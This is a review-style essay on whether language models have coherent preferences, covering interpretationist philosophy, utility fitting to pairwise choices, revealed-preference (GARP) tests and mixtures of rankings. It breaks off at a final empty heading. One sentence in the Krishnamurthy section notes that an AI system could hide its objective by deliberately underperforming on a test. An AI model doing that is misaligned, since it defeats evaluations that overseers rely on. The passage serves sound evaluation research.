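Armstrong and Mindermann write as though there is a true reward function behind an agent's behaviour, even if nobody can find it. Some philosophers reject this picture. According to interpretationism, which Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, trace to Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it is the best way to make sense of what it does, whatever its internal structure. If this is right, a researcher who has found the desires that best explain a model's choices has found its desires, and there is nothing further to discover.

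One worry is that the view attributes beliefs and desires too freely. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) points out that some versions would attribute them to thermometers. Dennett avoids this by attributing beliefs and desires to a system only when doing so explains its behaviour better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. Thermal expansion already explains why a thermometer reads 20 degrees, so adding a desire to report the temperature accurately would explain nothing more.

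Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply interpretationism to chatbots in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* They insist that the beliefs and desires it attributes to chatbots are real and not just a convenient way of talking. Goldstein compares them to tectonic plates, which exist if the best theory of geology needs them to explain the data. On this view, beliefs and desires likewise exist if the best theory of psychology needs them to explain behaviour.

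Inconsistency therefore matters more to an interpretationist than to someone who thinks that a model's values are hidden inside it. The second person would treat a flipped answer as weak evidence about those values, while an interpretationist would take enough flipped answers to mean that the model has no such values. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, think that instability is potentially the most serious threat to the idea that chatbots have beliefs and desires, and suggest two ways to answer it.

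One way to interpret inconsistent choices is to treat each conversation as a separate agent with its own desires. A model that recommends the clinic over the library to one user and the library over the clinic to another would be no more inconsistent than two people who disagree. This seems reasonable for a model that is playing chess in one conversation and writing poetry in another. But it also means that a questionnaire with a fresh conversation for every question surveys many agents, and if their combined answers fit a single ranking, we need some other explanation for why they agree.

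Their other suggestion is that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the varied answers, and that the model doesn't always say what it believes. This explanation could be stretched to fit almost any answer, since almost any answer might please somebody. A researcher can make it precise by predicting that a model with this goal will change its answer when the user reveals a different opinion, but not when only the labels on the options change.

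Interpretationists also have to say what makes one explanation better than another. Armstrong and Mindermann's results suggest that fit and simplicity aren't enough. Davidson's answer was charity, which means assuming that the agent is mostly rational and mostly right about the world. This normative assumption rules out the anti-greedy explanation. But it is less useful for deciding whether a model has a goal or merely a set of habits, because it already assumes a rational agent. If two explanations remain equally good by every reasonable standard, an interpretationist can say that there is no fact about which is correct.

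Many philosophers reject the view, which is also called interpretivism. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who calls it very controversial and says that most philosophers do not think the right kind of behaviour is enough for belief. In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita argues that the view attributes mental states to too many artificial systems.

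Opponents of interpretationism could point to a table of stored answers. Mazeika and colleagues' 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and a programmer could rank the outcomes and store the resulting answer for every pair. The table would pass any test of coherence on those outcomes without weighing anything. An interpretationist can reply that the table would fail if asked about a 501st outcome, and that its behaviour is better explained by looking up answers than by any desire. This reply seems right for the table, but a large enough set of heuristics could also handle many new outcomes.

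Trained systems may choose by following many specific rules rather than a few general principles. Goldstein and Levinstein mention research on a model that learned to play the board game Othello. Some researchers concluded that it used thousands of one-off rules to choose its moves. They could not have reached this conclusion from its moves alone.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) also argues that systems with the same outward behaviour can differ greatly inside, but its example is less convincing. It compares agents that maximise reward with agents that try to keep as many paths of action open as possible. Both can do equally well at a task, but the second kind behaves in much more varied ways, so an observer who watched for long enough could tell them apart from their behaviour alone.

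People who think a model's internal structure matters want to examine it directly. Goldstein and Levinstein use "representationalism" for the theory that a model prefers clinics to libraries only if it has internal states that represent both and play the right part in producing its choices. They expect the question of whether a model has such states to be easier to settle than the interpretationist question, because researchers can inspect every number inside a language model, which nobody can do with a brain. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes a research programme that would use a system's mechanisms and behaviour together to work out what it believes and desires.

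Researchers who look inside a model still need to study its choices. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, argue that current methods for examining a model's internals are too fragile to identify beliefs and desires on their own. They discuss four conditions that an internal state should meet to count as a belief: it should usually be true, fit with the system's other beliefs, appear across different subjects and guide what the system does. A preference would need to meet similar conditions, except for truth. If researchers found a pattern of activity that seemed to encode a preference for clinics, they would still have to check, across many questions and wordings, that the model chose clinics when the pattern was active.

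## Testing whether one utility function fits a model's choices

Researchers have two main ways to measure how well one utility function accounts for a model's choices. They can have the model choose between pairs of outcomes, fit a utility function to some of its answers, and see how well that function predicts the rest. Or they can use a method economists developed to study shoppers: give the model a budget and a set of prices, and look for contradictions in what it buys.

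### Fitting a utility function to pairwise choices

Mazeika and colleagues described two outcomes at a time as observations about the state of the world and asked the model which state it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question 20 times, ten times with the outcomes in each order. To limit the number of queries, they fitted the utilities to 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs. They favoured pairs whose outcomes had similar estimated utilities and had so far appeared in few comparisons.

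A model may pick the clinic over the school in 14 answers out of 20, and an ordinary utility function has no way to represent that. The team therefore used a random utility model named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It treats the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ². Every choice involves a fresh random draw from each of the two curves, and the outcome with the higher draw wins. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

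P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( [μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)] / √[σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)] )

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. Suppose the clinic, the school and the library have means of 1, 0.5 and 0, and each has a variance of 0.5. The formula gives the clinic a 69 per cent chance of beating the school and an 84 per cent chance of beating the library. How often one outcome beats another thus indicates how far apart they are, as well as which is higher.

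Fitting 1,000 numbers (a mean and a variance for each outcome) will always produce some utility function, even from random answers. To guard against this, the team tested each function on pairs they had left out of the fitting. The formula gives *x* more than a 50 per cent chance exactly when its mean is higher, so the means form a ranking. The held-out accuracy is the share of these new pairs in which the higher-ranked outcome is also the one the model usually picks. The team compared GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with a program that answers at random:

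| | GPT-4o | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | 92.0% | 50.3% |
| Average share of answers going to the more popular outcome | 90.3% | 58.7% |
| Groups of three outcomes that form a cycle | about 2.5% | about 33% |

Random answers score above 50 per cent on the second measure because 20 coin tosses seldom split evenly. The cycle rates are converted from the logarithms that Mazeika and colleagues report. They say the rate is below 1 per cent for the largest models, which GPT-4o's figure does not quite match. Their random baseline is also above the 25 per cent that independent coin tosses should give. Despite these discrepancies, GPT-4o's rate is far below chance.

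An accuracy of 92 per cent still leaves about one pair in twelve where the ranking predicts the wrong choice. If nearly all of those pairs are close calls, the errors are consistent with a model that has a goal and a little noise. If the pairs share some feature, such as a mention of money, they suggest a heuristic. The accuracy figure can't distinguish these cases. It is also fairly lenient, because it ignores how often the model chooses the favoured outcome. Strong stochastic transitivity is a stricter condition that applies to those rates.

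Fit improved with capability, which the team measured by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Across models, MMLU scores correlated at 0.76 with held-out accuracy and at −0.79 with the logarithm of the cycle rate. Emerging values would explain this trend, but it could also arise because stronger models misread fewer questions. A small model might have much the same preferences as a large one but express them with more noise, which would worsen the fit.

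### Risk, means to ends, and activity inside the model

Coherence applies to choices involving risk as well as to guaranteed outcomes, so the team also had models compare lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, with other outcomes. They estimated each lottery's utility from the answers and compared it with the lottery's expected utility. If the clinic has a utility of 10 and the library 1, as in the earlier example, a coin toss between them has an expected utility of 5.5. A model whose choices imply a utility of 7 for the coin toss has an error of 1.5.

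The average error fell as MMLU scores rose, with a correlation of −0.87. It also fell with rising scores, though less steadily, when the question gave no probabilities. For instance, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election should match the weighted average for the individual candidates. This test is more demanding than it may seem, because the distances between utilities come from how often a model picks one outcome over another, and nothing in the fitting forces those distances to predict how it treats risk. But models have also read many textbooks that explain how to calculate an expected value, which could help them pass.

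The team also tested whether models value some outcomes as means to others. They wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting points and two endings. In one, a man has a 70 per cent chance of promotion if he works hard and 20 per cent if he doesn't. A model that cares about the endings should value each starting point according to where it is likely to lead. More capable models came closer to this pattern. The fit was much worse when the team substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making promotion less likely. The models' answers therefore seem to reflect which outcomes usually lead to which in the real world.

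The team also asked open questions, such as which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the painting with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. That is impressive given how many paintings they could have named, but the utilities still failed to predict a sizeable minority of answers.

Finally, the team looked for utilities inside the models. As a model read a description of a single outcome, they used linear probes to predict the outcome's fitted mean and variance from weighted sums of the numbers the network computed. For a model with one billion parameters, the probe's outputs predicted choices barely better than chance. For one with 70 billion, they predicted choices nearly as accurately as the fitted utilities did.

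The probe result is evidence against the models choosing from a table of stored answers, the kind opponents of interpretationism might imagine. Such a table would work without evaluating each outcome separately, but the larger models compute something like an evaluation of one outcome before they see the alternative. That evaluation could still be the sum of many heuristics, each adding a little for a cue such as "cured" or "$500,000". It could also be an estimate of how much people would like the outcome, which a model would need anyway to predict human text well. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it to choose.

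### Signs of imitation in a coherent ranking

Some of the team's other results fit imitation fairly well. As models became more capable, their utilities became more alike, even across developers. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models were pretrained on overlapping data. If so, a large part of the ranking comes from the text that all these models learned to predict.

The team also had a model answer as American politicians by opening the question with a line such as "You are Joe Biden". The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with those of the simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with those of the simulated Donald Trump. One network can therefore produce different rankings depending on whom it is playing. The ranking it gives without such a prompt may belong to the character that developers trained it to play by default.

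GPT-4o also chose between money now and money later much as people do. People tend to discount the future hyperbolically, so a delay matters less to them when it is further away. The team offered GPT-4o $1,000 immediately or various sums after one to 60 months, and a hyperbolic curve fitted its answers closely while an exponential one fitted poorly. The difference matters because a hyperbolic discounter changes its mind as time passes. Suppose it divides the value of a sum by 1 + 0.1*t*, where *t* is the delay in months. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,050 in a month, because the later sum is worth only about $955 to it. But it prefers $1,050 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12, and after a year has passed it will want to switch. At any one moment these preferences form a consistent ranking, so asking all the questions at once will not reveal the inconsistency.

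### What the answers license

Critics who discussed the paper online mostly accepted that the answers were consistent with each other but disputed what follows from that. One discussed the claim that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The critic thought the experiment gave very little evidence about what advice GPT-4o would give in a war, how it would compare charities, or how many workplace deaths it would accept if it ran a company, even though the claim sounds like a prediction about such cases. A person who has to choose "A" or "B" may reject the question and still pick a letter, which may have no connection with what they would do.

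Another critic objected to the conclusion that utility maximisation shapes what models write. The critic argued that the experiments show that models answer simple questions consistently, but a utility maximiser would also need to act consistently in varied settings where its actions have consequences.

The paper's first author replied that the open questions do test free decisions, since a language model acts by writing. The author also argued that stated attitudes matter in their own right, because we would worry about someone who said they hated people from a certain country, even without evidence that they would ever hurt one. This is a fair defence of studying the answers, but the critics are right that a good fit on a questionnaire is weak evidence about what a model would do with a budget or a weapon.

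### Position bias and indifference

A critic in the same discussion found that the order of the options affected the model's answers. The critic asked GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, to choose between receiving $30 and saving a person from a terminal illness. The model took the money 68 per cent of the time when the life was listed first, but saved the life more than 99.9 per cent of the time when it was listed second. It favoured the second option in both cases, which is an example of position bias. The team averages the results from the two orders, which here gives a moderate preference for saving the life.

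The first author tried to reproduce the result, but the model always saved the life. When the critic repeated the identical question in several sessions, the model favoured the money in some and the life in others. The exact figures are therefore doubtful, but position bias is not in dispute. Mazeika and colleagues report that even the strongest models they tested sometimes chose the same letter after the two options were swapped. On comparisons where the model had no firm preference, GPT-4o leaned towards "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards "B".

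They interpret always answering "A", whichever option is listed first, as a way of expressing indifference when the question allows no neutral answer. For example, when GPT-4o chose between a car and a sum of money, it took the car over $1,000 and took $10,000 over the car, regardless of order. At $3,000, it answered "A" in both orders. They also found that averaging over the two orders made utility functions fit much better across many models, which they consider strong evidence that "always pick A" stands for a tie.

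The improvement in fit from averaging over both orders is weaker evidence of indifference than the paper suggests. Suppose a model habitually favours the first option, adding a fixed bonus *b* to whatever comes first. Let *d* be the advantage of *x* over *y*, measured on the scale inside Φ. The model picks *x* with probability Φ(*d* + *b*) when *x* comes first and Φ(*d* − *b*) when it comes second. The average of these is exactly one half when *d* is zero, and above one half whenever *d* is positive. Averaging therefore recovers the right ranking whether the model is expressing indifference or has a habit that tips close decisions. The distinction doesn't matter for the ranking, but it does for explaining what produces the choices, because a habit of this kind is a trained heuristic.

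Testing more sums between $1,000 and $10,000 would help to tell the two apart. A model that is indifferent between the car and $3,000, and prefers more money to less, should choose $3,500 over the car. If the model still answers "A" in both orders at $2,000, $3,500 and $6,000, it is not indifferent in the ordinary sense. It may have a preferential gap, like the person choosing between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, or its habit of answering "A" may be strong enough to outweigh a difference of several thousand dollars.

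Researchers could also add a neutral answer. If position bias expresses indifference, a model should choose "no preference" on the pairs where it used to pick the same letter in both orders, and rarely on others. If it firmly prefers a life over $30 when the neutral answer is available, but goes back to picking the second option when that answer is removed, the bias is a habit rather than a sign of indifference.

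*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested three assumptions behind surveys that compare models' values with those of different cultures: that the results reflect the model and not the survey's design, that agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others, and that a prompt can reliably make a model take a given culture's perspective. The paper reported significant limitations in these surveys and called for systematic robustness checks. The first assumption matters most for pairwise choices, because a ranking that depends on the answer format partly reflects the format and not just the model.

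### Exchange rates between lives

Mazeika and colleagues checked robustness by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, rewording the request, relabelling the options and placing the questions in the middle of long software-engineering tasks. For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes. But a high correlation across a long, varied list can hide large changes among outcomes that started with similar utilities, and the paper's most striking claims depend on such outcomes.

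To compare lives in different countries, the team fitted the utility of saving *N* people from country X with a curve, *a* ln *N* + *b*, where *a* and *b* can vary by country. The exchange rate is the ratio of numbers at which two countries' curves give the same utility. If *a* is the same for both, the ratio is *e* to the power of (the difference in *b*)/*a*, so exchange rates magnify modest differences in utility. With *a* = 0.5, a difference of 1.15 in *b* gives a rate of about 10 to 1, and half that difference gives about 3 to 1.

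The model's choices depended on how the question described the alternatives. The critic who tested the $30 question noticed that GPT-4o-mini seemed to be judging which piece of news it would rather hear. Someone who hears that a stranger has recovered from an illness need not assume that taking $30 would have prevented the recovery. News can also imply other things about the world. Saving an American from dying of malaria is good for the patient, but news of it may also mean that malaria is spreading in the United States.

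The critic reran the experiment, spelling out in each option who would be saved and who would die. GPT-4o's exchange rate fell from 6.2 to 1.7 American lives per Japanese life, and from 5.9 to 1.4 Christian lives per atheist life. The groups stayed in the same order, but the gaps between them shrank.

The first author replied that the team had meant to ask about news, so the reworded options described different states of the world and could reasonably have different utilities. But the author agreed that the models do not contain a single utility function. The team had also found that exchange rates moved much closer to 1 when a model could reason before answering. The author interpreted this to mean that how good an outcome seems to a model depends on how much it can think.

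That reply is compatible with the claim that the models' answers have structure, but it considerably weakens the claim that the models have one goal. A system that put a fixed weight on each nationality should apply that weight however long it thinks. An association that affects quick answers but fades on reflection looks more like a heuristic, or a prejudice picked up from text, that reasoning partly corrects.

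### Budgets, prices and revealed preference

Another weakness of pairwise choices is that each answer contains very little information. Economists learn more from each choice by letting the person decide how much of each thing to buy. Suppose a donor has $9 to divide between school meals and mosquito nets. When a meal costs $2 and a net costs $1, the donor buys four meals and one net. When a meal costs $1 and a net costs $2, the donor buys one meal and four nets.

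Each purchase uses the whole $9. At the first prices, the second bundle would have cost only $6, so the donor chose four meals and a net when they could have bought one meal and four nets and had $3 left. At the second prices, the first bundle would have cost $6, but the donor bought the second. If the donor values both meals and nets, no utility function can account for both purchases, because the first purchase implies that the first bundle is better and the second implies that it is worse.

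Economists call the general rule the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. One bundle is directly revealed preferred to another if the buyer chose it when they could have afforded the other. These comparisons can form chains, from a first bundle to a second, then to a third, and so on. If a chain leads from bundle *x* to bundle *y*, GARP requires that *x* cost at least as much as the buyer's budget when they chose *y*. The donor's choices break this rule with a chain of one comparison.

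Afriat's theorem, from 1967, shows that this rule is exactly the right one. A finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function, in which more of a good is always better, would lead a buyer to make all of them. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, sets out a version that also shows how to find the function. For each purchase *t*, one looks for a utility *u*ₜ and a positive number λₜ such that, for every other purchase *s*,

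*u*ₛ − *u*ₜ ≤ λₜ × (cost of bundle *s* at the prices of *t* − cost of bundle *t* at those prices).

For the donor, the inequalities require *u*₂ − *u*₁ to be at most −3λ₁ and *u*₁ − *u*₂ to be at most −3λ₂. Each utility would have to be lower than the other, so there is no solution. A second donor pays for two meals and five nets at the first prices, and five meals and two nets at the second. Each bundle would have cost $12 when the donor chose the other, which is more than the $9 budget. A function that fits both choices is the smaller of 2*m* + *n* and *m* + 2*n*, where *m* is the number of meals and *n* the number of nets. At either set of prices, no $9 bundle can score above 9, and both of the donor's choices score exactly 9.

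This function is only one of many that would fit, so Krishnamurthy recommends estimating the whole set of them rather than a single best guess. The book's main application is to an opponent's radar. An observer probes the radar by moving a drone in different ways, records the radar's responses, and uses Afriat's theorem to test whether they are consistent with maximising a utility function. The book also considers how a radar could hide its objective by deliberately responding less well than it can. An AI system could in principle do the same, so a failed test does not prove that the system has no goal.

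### Measuring how far choices are from consistency

A buyer who makes a thousand careful purchases and one slip fails GARP just as the erratic donor does. Economists therefore use an efficiency index, which Afriat proposed in 1973. To compute it, they shrink the budgets used in the comparisons until the contradictions disappear. At an index of *e*, a purchase counts as evidence that the buyer preferred it to another bundle only if the other bundle would have cost at most *e* times what the buyer spent. Both times, the bundle the donor rejected would have cost $6 of the $9 budget, so the contradiction lasts until the budgets shrink to 6/9 of their size, and the index is about 0.67. A buyer whose choices satisfy GARP has an index of 1.

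*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using such measures to evaluate and train language models. It argues that theorems like Afriat's suit this purpose because they give a condition that is both necessary and sufficient for choices to be consistent with utility maximisation. If a model's choices satisfy the axiom, no further test of those choices could show that they conflict with utility maximisation. The researcher also needs only the model's responses to invented shopping problems, not correct answers or human ratings.

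Andrews points out a flaw in the index: it can equal 1 even when GARP fails. Suppose the donor again buys four meals and a net with $9 at the first prices. At the second prices, with a budget of $15, the donor buys one meal and seven nets. That bundle would have cost exactly $9 at the first prices, so the two choices contradict each other. But reducing the budgets even slightly makes that bundle unaffordable at the first prices, which removes the contradiction. Andrews proves that drawing the prices at random from a continuous range makes such exact ties almost impossible.

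We can also measure how much money an adversary could extract. In the original example, the adversary could buy each bundle where it costs $6 and sell it to the donor where the donor will pay $9, making $6 on sales of $18. Such measures are positive whenever GARP fails, but they can jump after a tiny change in the choices, which makes them awkward to use in training.

### Why a test needs power against random choice

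A high index means little if a buyer who chose at random would also score highly. Suppose a donor picks a random point on each of the two $9 budgets. The choices contradict each other only if the donor buys at least three meals when meals are more expensive and at least three nets when nets are more expensive. The donor can buy at most 4.5 of the more expensive item, so each event has a probability of one third, and both happen one time in nine. A random donor would therefore pass this test 89 per cent of the time.

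Adding budgets improves the test. With twenty such pairs, a random donor has at most about a 9 per cent chance of passing. The budgets also have to cross for the test to have any power. If the prices stay at $2 and $1 while the budget grows from $9 to $18, no pair of choices that spends both budgets in full can break the rule.

As Andrews recounts, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 to allocate budgets in four areas: risk, time, social preferences and food. Its average index was above 0.997 in every area, higher than people's average in comparable experiments. Chen and colleagues judged their tests powerful enough for their purposes, but each involved only two goods and a fairly small number of budgets. Andrews expects tests with more goods and budgets to find more violations. Such tests are practical with models, which can answer thousands of questions, far more than a human volunteer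 could.

Results for people suggest how hard a longer test can be to pass. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, analysed an experiment in which 154 people each made 50 choices among three goods. Only 20 of them satisfied GARP across all 50 choices, and the average index was 0.870. This test and GPT-3.5's differed in the number of goods and budgets, so the two sets of figures don't show that GPT-3.5 is more rational than people. Aguiar and Kashaev also cite Nitsch and colleagues (2022), who found that the index depends heavily on the design of the test.

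### Six models that no single utility function fits

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of consistency on newer models in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. Companies are starting to have language models estimate what a customer would pay for things, and software then uses those estimates to make choices for the customer. This works only if the estimates agree with one another. Ford and colleagues gave six models short descriptions of people's preferences about flights, apartments and hotels, then asked for dollar amounts in two ways. They asked how much the person would pay for an item. They also described two items with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

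Answers to the two kinds of question should agree. Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay up to $400 for one flight and $460 for another, and the tickets cost $360 and $380. The traveller would gain $40 from the first and $80 from the second, so the second ticket could cost $40 more before the two were equally attractive. If the model's direct answer is $10, it is $30 lower than its estimates imply.

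For the overall test, the team allowed each item any dollar value and looked for the set of values that came closest to all of a model's average answers. They assumed only that a person's gain from an offer is the item's value minus its price. They tested nine groups of questions separately, three in each area, with 15 answers to each question. All six models failed. For five of them, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, no set of values fitted the answers in any group. For Qwen 3.6 27B, the team could rule out a fit in four groups.

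Qwen had the fewest statistically clear failures but the largest average error on hotels, at 45 per cent of the typical price. This is most likely because its answers varied more from one attempt to the next, which reduces the test's statistical power to distinguish a real inconsistency from noise. For flights and apartments, the errors were modest in every model, between 1.6 and 6.1 per cent.

Much of the inconsistency came from the form of the question. Depending on the model, the two kinds of question gave clearly different results in 42 to 88 per cent of comparisons. In 2 to 12.5 per cent they favoured opposite options, so software using one kind would have bought a different flight or room from software using the other. The team also compared direct judgements about two offers with the sum of judgements that went through an intermediate offer. The mismatches in this test were generally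 smaller and varied more between models.

These results are compatible with the good fit that Mazeika and colleagues found. Mazeika and colleagues asked every question in essentially one form and checked only the direction of each choice, whereas Ford and colleagues used two forms and checked the size of each judgement. A model can rank three flights perfectly and still give dollar amounts that don't add up. The models in the later experiment were also estimating someone else's preferences, so their failures are weak evidence about any goal of their own and more relevant to imitation. A model that accurately portrayed a traveller with settled values would have passed, but a real traveller might not, since people's stated willingness to pay also depends on how they are asked. As Ford and colleagues suggest, researchers could find out by asking people the same questions.

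### Passing the test without a goal

A forecasting program shows how coherent choices might arise without a goal. Aguiar and Kashaev took Chronos-2, an Amazon model that predicts how series of numbers will continue, and trained it further on the purchases of 40,000 invented shoppers whose choices all satisfied GARP. This reduced its errors in predicting real people's purchases by 17 to 31 per cent, depending on how far ahead it predicted. They expect its predictions to share some of the properties of rational demand. The program has learned what consistent shoppers buy, but there is no reason to think it wants any of the goods. A language model could learn the same pattern from text.

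Andrews proposes penalising models during training for violating GARP. This might well make them more reliable, but it would make it even harder to infer a goal from consistent choices, because a model that had learned to satisfy GARP would pass the test whether or not it had one. Andrews stresses that a coherent model can have any objective, and recommends giving the model one fixed role for each batch of questions. Wen (2025), whom Andrews cites, found that assigning models expert personas such as "economist" made their choices considerably less consistent with GARP.

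### The amount of inconsistency and its kind

An efficiency index measures how inconsistent a set of choices is, but different causes can produce the same index. Suppose the donor with an index of 0.67 is a language model. It may give more to whichever charity has the higher price, perhaps because it learned from people that expensive things are better. Or the first question may have listed meals first and the second nets first, and the model may give more to whichever is listed first. The purchases and the index are the same in both cases. Held-out accuracy has the same limitation, since two models can each reach 92 per cent while making different mistakes.

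Economists can get further with the Slutsky matrix, a table of how purchases respond to prices. Each entry gives the change in purchases of one good when the price of some good rises slightly and the buyer receives just enough extra money to afford the old bundle. If the buyer is maximising a utility function, this table must have three mathematical properties. Aguiar and Serrano (2017) measure how large a correction the table would need to have all three, and classify departures from rationality by which properties fail:

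- **Negative semidefiniteness.** A buyer who has received this compensation should not buy more of a good because its price has gone up. The donor does something similar, by buying more meals when meals are dear.
- **Singularity.** If every price and the budget double, purchases should stay the same. A model that gives a different split when the researcher quotes the same amounts in cents instead of dollars fails here, which suggests that it is reacting to the size of the numbers.
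- **Symmetry.** A rise in the price of meals should affect purchases of nets exactly as much as an equal rise in the price of nets affects purchases of meals. If a buyer spends the whole budget and passes the singularity condition, this can fail only with three or more goods. It can produce longer cycles even when no two purchases contradict each other directly.

This method needs many more choices than a GARP test, because the researcher has to estimate how purchases respond to small changes in every price. It also classifies inconsistencies by form rather than cause. The model that favours expensive charities and the model that favours the first one listed would produce the same table if the more expensive charity always came first. To tell them apart, the researcher has to reorder the charities without changing their prices.

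## Cycles that come from mixing several rankings

A model could follow a consistent ranking in every conversation and still produce a preference cycle across conversations, if the ranking it follows varies between them. A cycle therefore doesn't prove that the model has no ranking of its options.

Take the clinic, the school and the library again, and suppose that in each new conversation a model picks one of three rankings at random:

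- clinic, school, library;
- school, library, clinic;
- library, clinic, school.

Two of the three rankings put the clinic above the school, two put the school above the library, and two put the library above the clinic. The model therefore makes each of those choices two-thirds of the time, and together they form a cycle. Repeating the questions and taking the majority answers would only make this cycle clearer.

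The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem for elections in 1785, where three voters with these rankings would produce a majority for each choice in the cycle. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) points out that one person can produce the same cycle. Its example is an academic adviser who teaches in three buildings and meets a student three times a week, always at whichever place is closest to that day's class. Over the term, the adviser picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. The adviser applies one sensible rule throughout, but the student sees only the choices and starts to doubt the adviser's rationality.

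*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) proposes that language models behave in a similar way. Millions of people with incompatible values wrote the text that a base model learns from, and post-training adds feedback from many raters whose standards may also differ. A model might therefore imitate one sort of person in one conversation and another sort in the next. Users would rarely notice, because each usually sees only one answer. Chawla and colleagues claim only that the choices look as if they came from several rankings, not that they have found those rankings inside a model.

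### Seven models and four tasks

They tested seven open-weight models on four tasks. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared every pair. In the two factual tasks, the models chose which of two US cities has more people and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. In the other two, they chose which of two jokes is funnier and which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice. The last task comes from the Moral Machine, an earlier experiment that put such dilemmas to the public. The team used four wordings of each question, showed each pair in both orders, and labelled the options with random letters.

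They first tested for strong stochastic transitivity. If a model picks A over B 80 per cent of the time and B over C 70 per cent of the time, this condition requires it to pick A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. Noise alone will cause some shortfalls, so they estimated how large those would be. They scored each item by its average win rate and fitted a curve that predicts the probability of winning from the gap between two scores. The curve could take any shape as long as a larger gap never lowered the probability. They then used it to simulate 1,000 sets of answers.

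The models' real shortfalls were larger than the simulated ones in nearly every combination of model and task. The excess remained when the team looked at one wording and one order at a time, so neither wording nor order can fully explain it. In one cycle, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

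The team then fitted a mixture of rankings. In their formula, the probability of choosing *i* over *j* is

P(*i* over *j*) = Σₖ πₖ [ αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ) ]

Here πₖ is how often the model uses ranking *k*, and θᵢₖ is item *i*'s score in that ranking. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ) turns a gap in scores into a probability, and αₖ is how often the model ignores the scores and picks either item with equal probability. With a score gap of 2, the model picks the higher-scoring item 88 per cent of the time if it never picks at random, and 80 per cent if it does so on one question in five. With one ranking and no random picks, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, which is closely related to the Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues used.

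The team summarised how many rankings a model uses with an effective number, exp(−Σ πₖ ln πₖ), where πₖ is the weight of ranking k. It equals 3 for three equally common rankings and falls towards 1 as one of them becomes dominant. The public's answers to the Moral Machine split into rankings with weights of 59, 26 and 15 per cent, which gives about 2.57. An asterisk in the table marks estimates for which the fitting procedure did not converge properly.

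| | Moral Machine | Jokes | Cities | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| People | 2.57 | – | – | – |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

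The most common human ranking spares children and pregnant women and sacrifices executives and criminals. The next most common does roughly the opposite, sparing doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B's single ranking correlates at 0.68 with the most common human one, as we would expect if the model had settled on one popular point of view. Gemma 3 12B's two rankings match neither of these human rankings. One of them spares pregnant women but sacrifices a child in a stroller, so a fitted ranking need not be a moral outlook that anyone holds.

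### Cycles about facts

Models' choices about cities and isotopes were also inconsistent, and conflicting values are not a plausible explanation there. Denver is the nineteenth-largest city in the United States. Two of DeepSeek-R1's rankings, which together account for 41 per cent of its choices, place Denver third, almost level with New York. Its most common ranking places Denver forty-first. Louisville's position was similarly unstable in Qwen 2.5 14B's rankings.

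Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion" when the question is factual and attribute it to plural values when the question is moral. But the choices have the same pattern in both cases, and the interpretations differ only because the subject does. A model that ranks pregnant women highly in some conversations and not in others may have two moral outlooks, or it may misjudge that one item, as DeepSeek-R1 misjudges Denver. Researchers therefore can't tell from a cycle in moral choices alone whether a model has plural values or is confused. They would learn more by checking whether the separate rankings match those of recognisable groups of people, as Gemma 4 31B's do.

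### How far to trust the number of rankings

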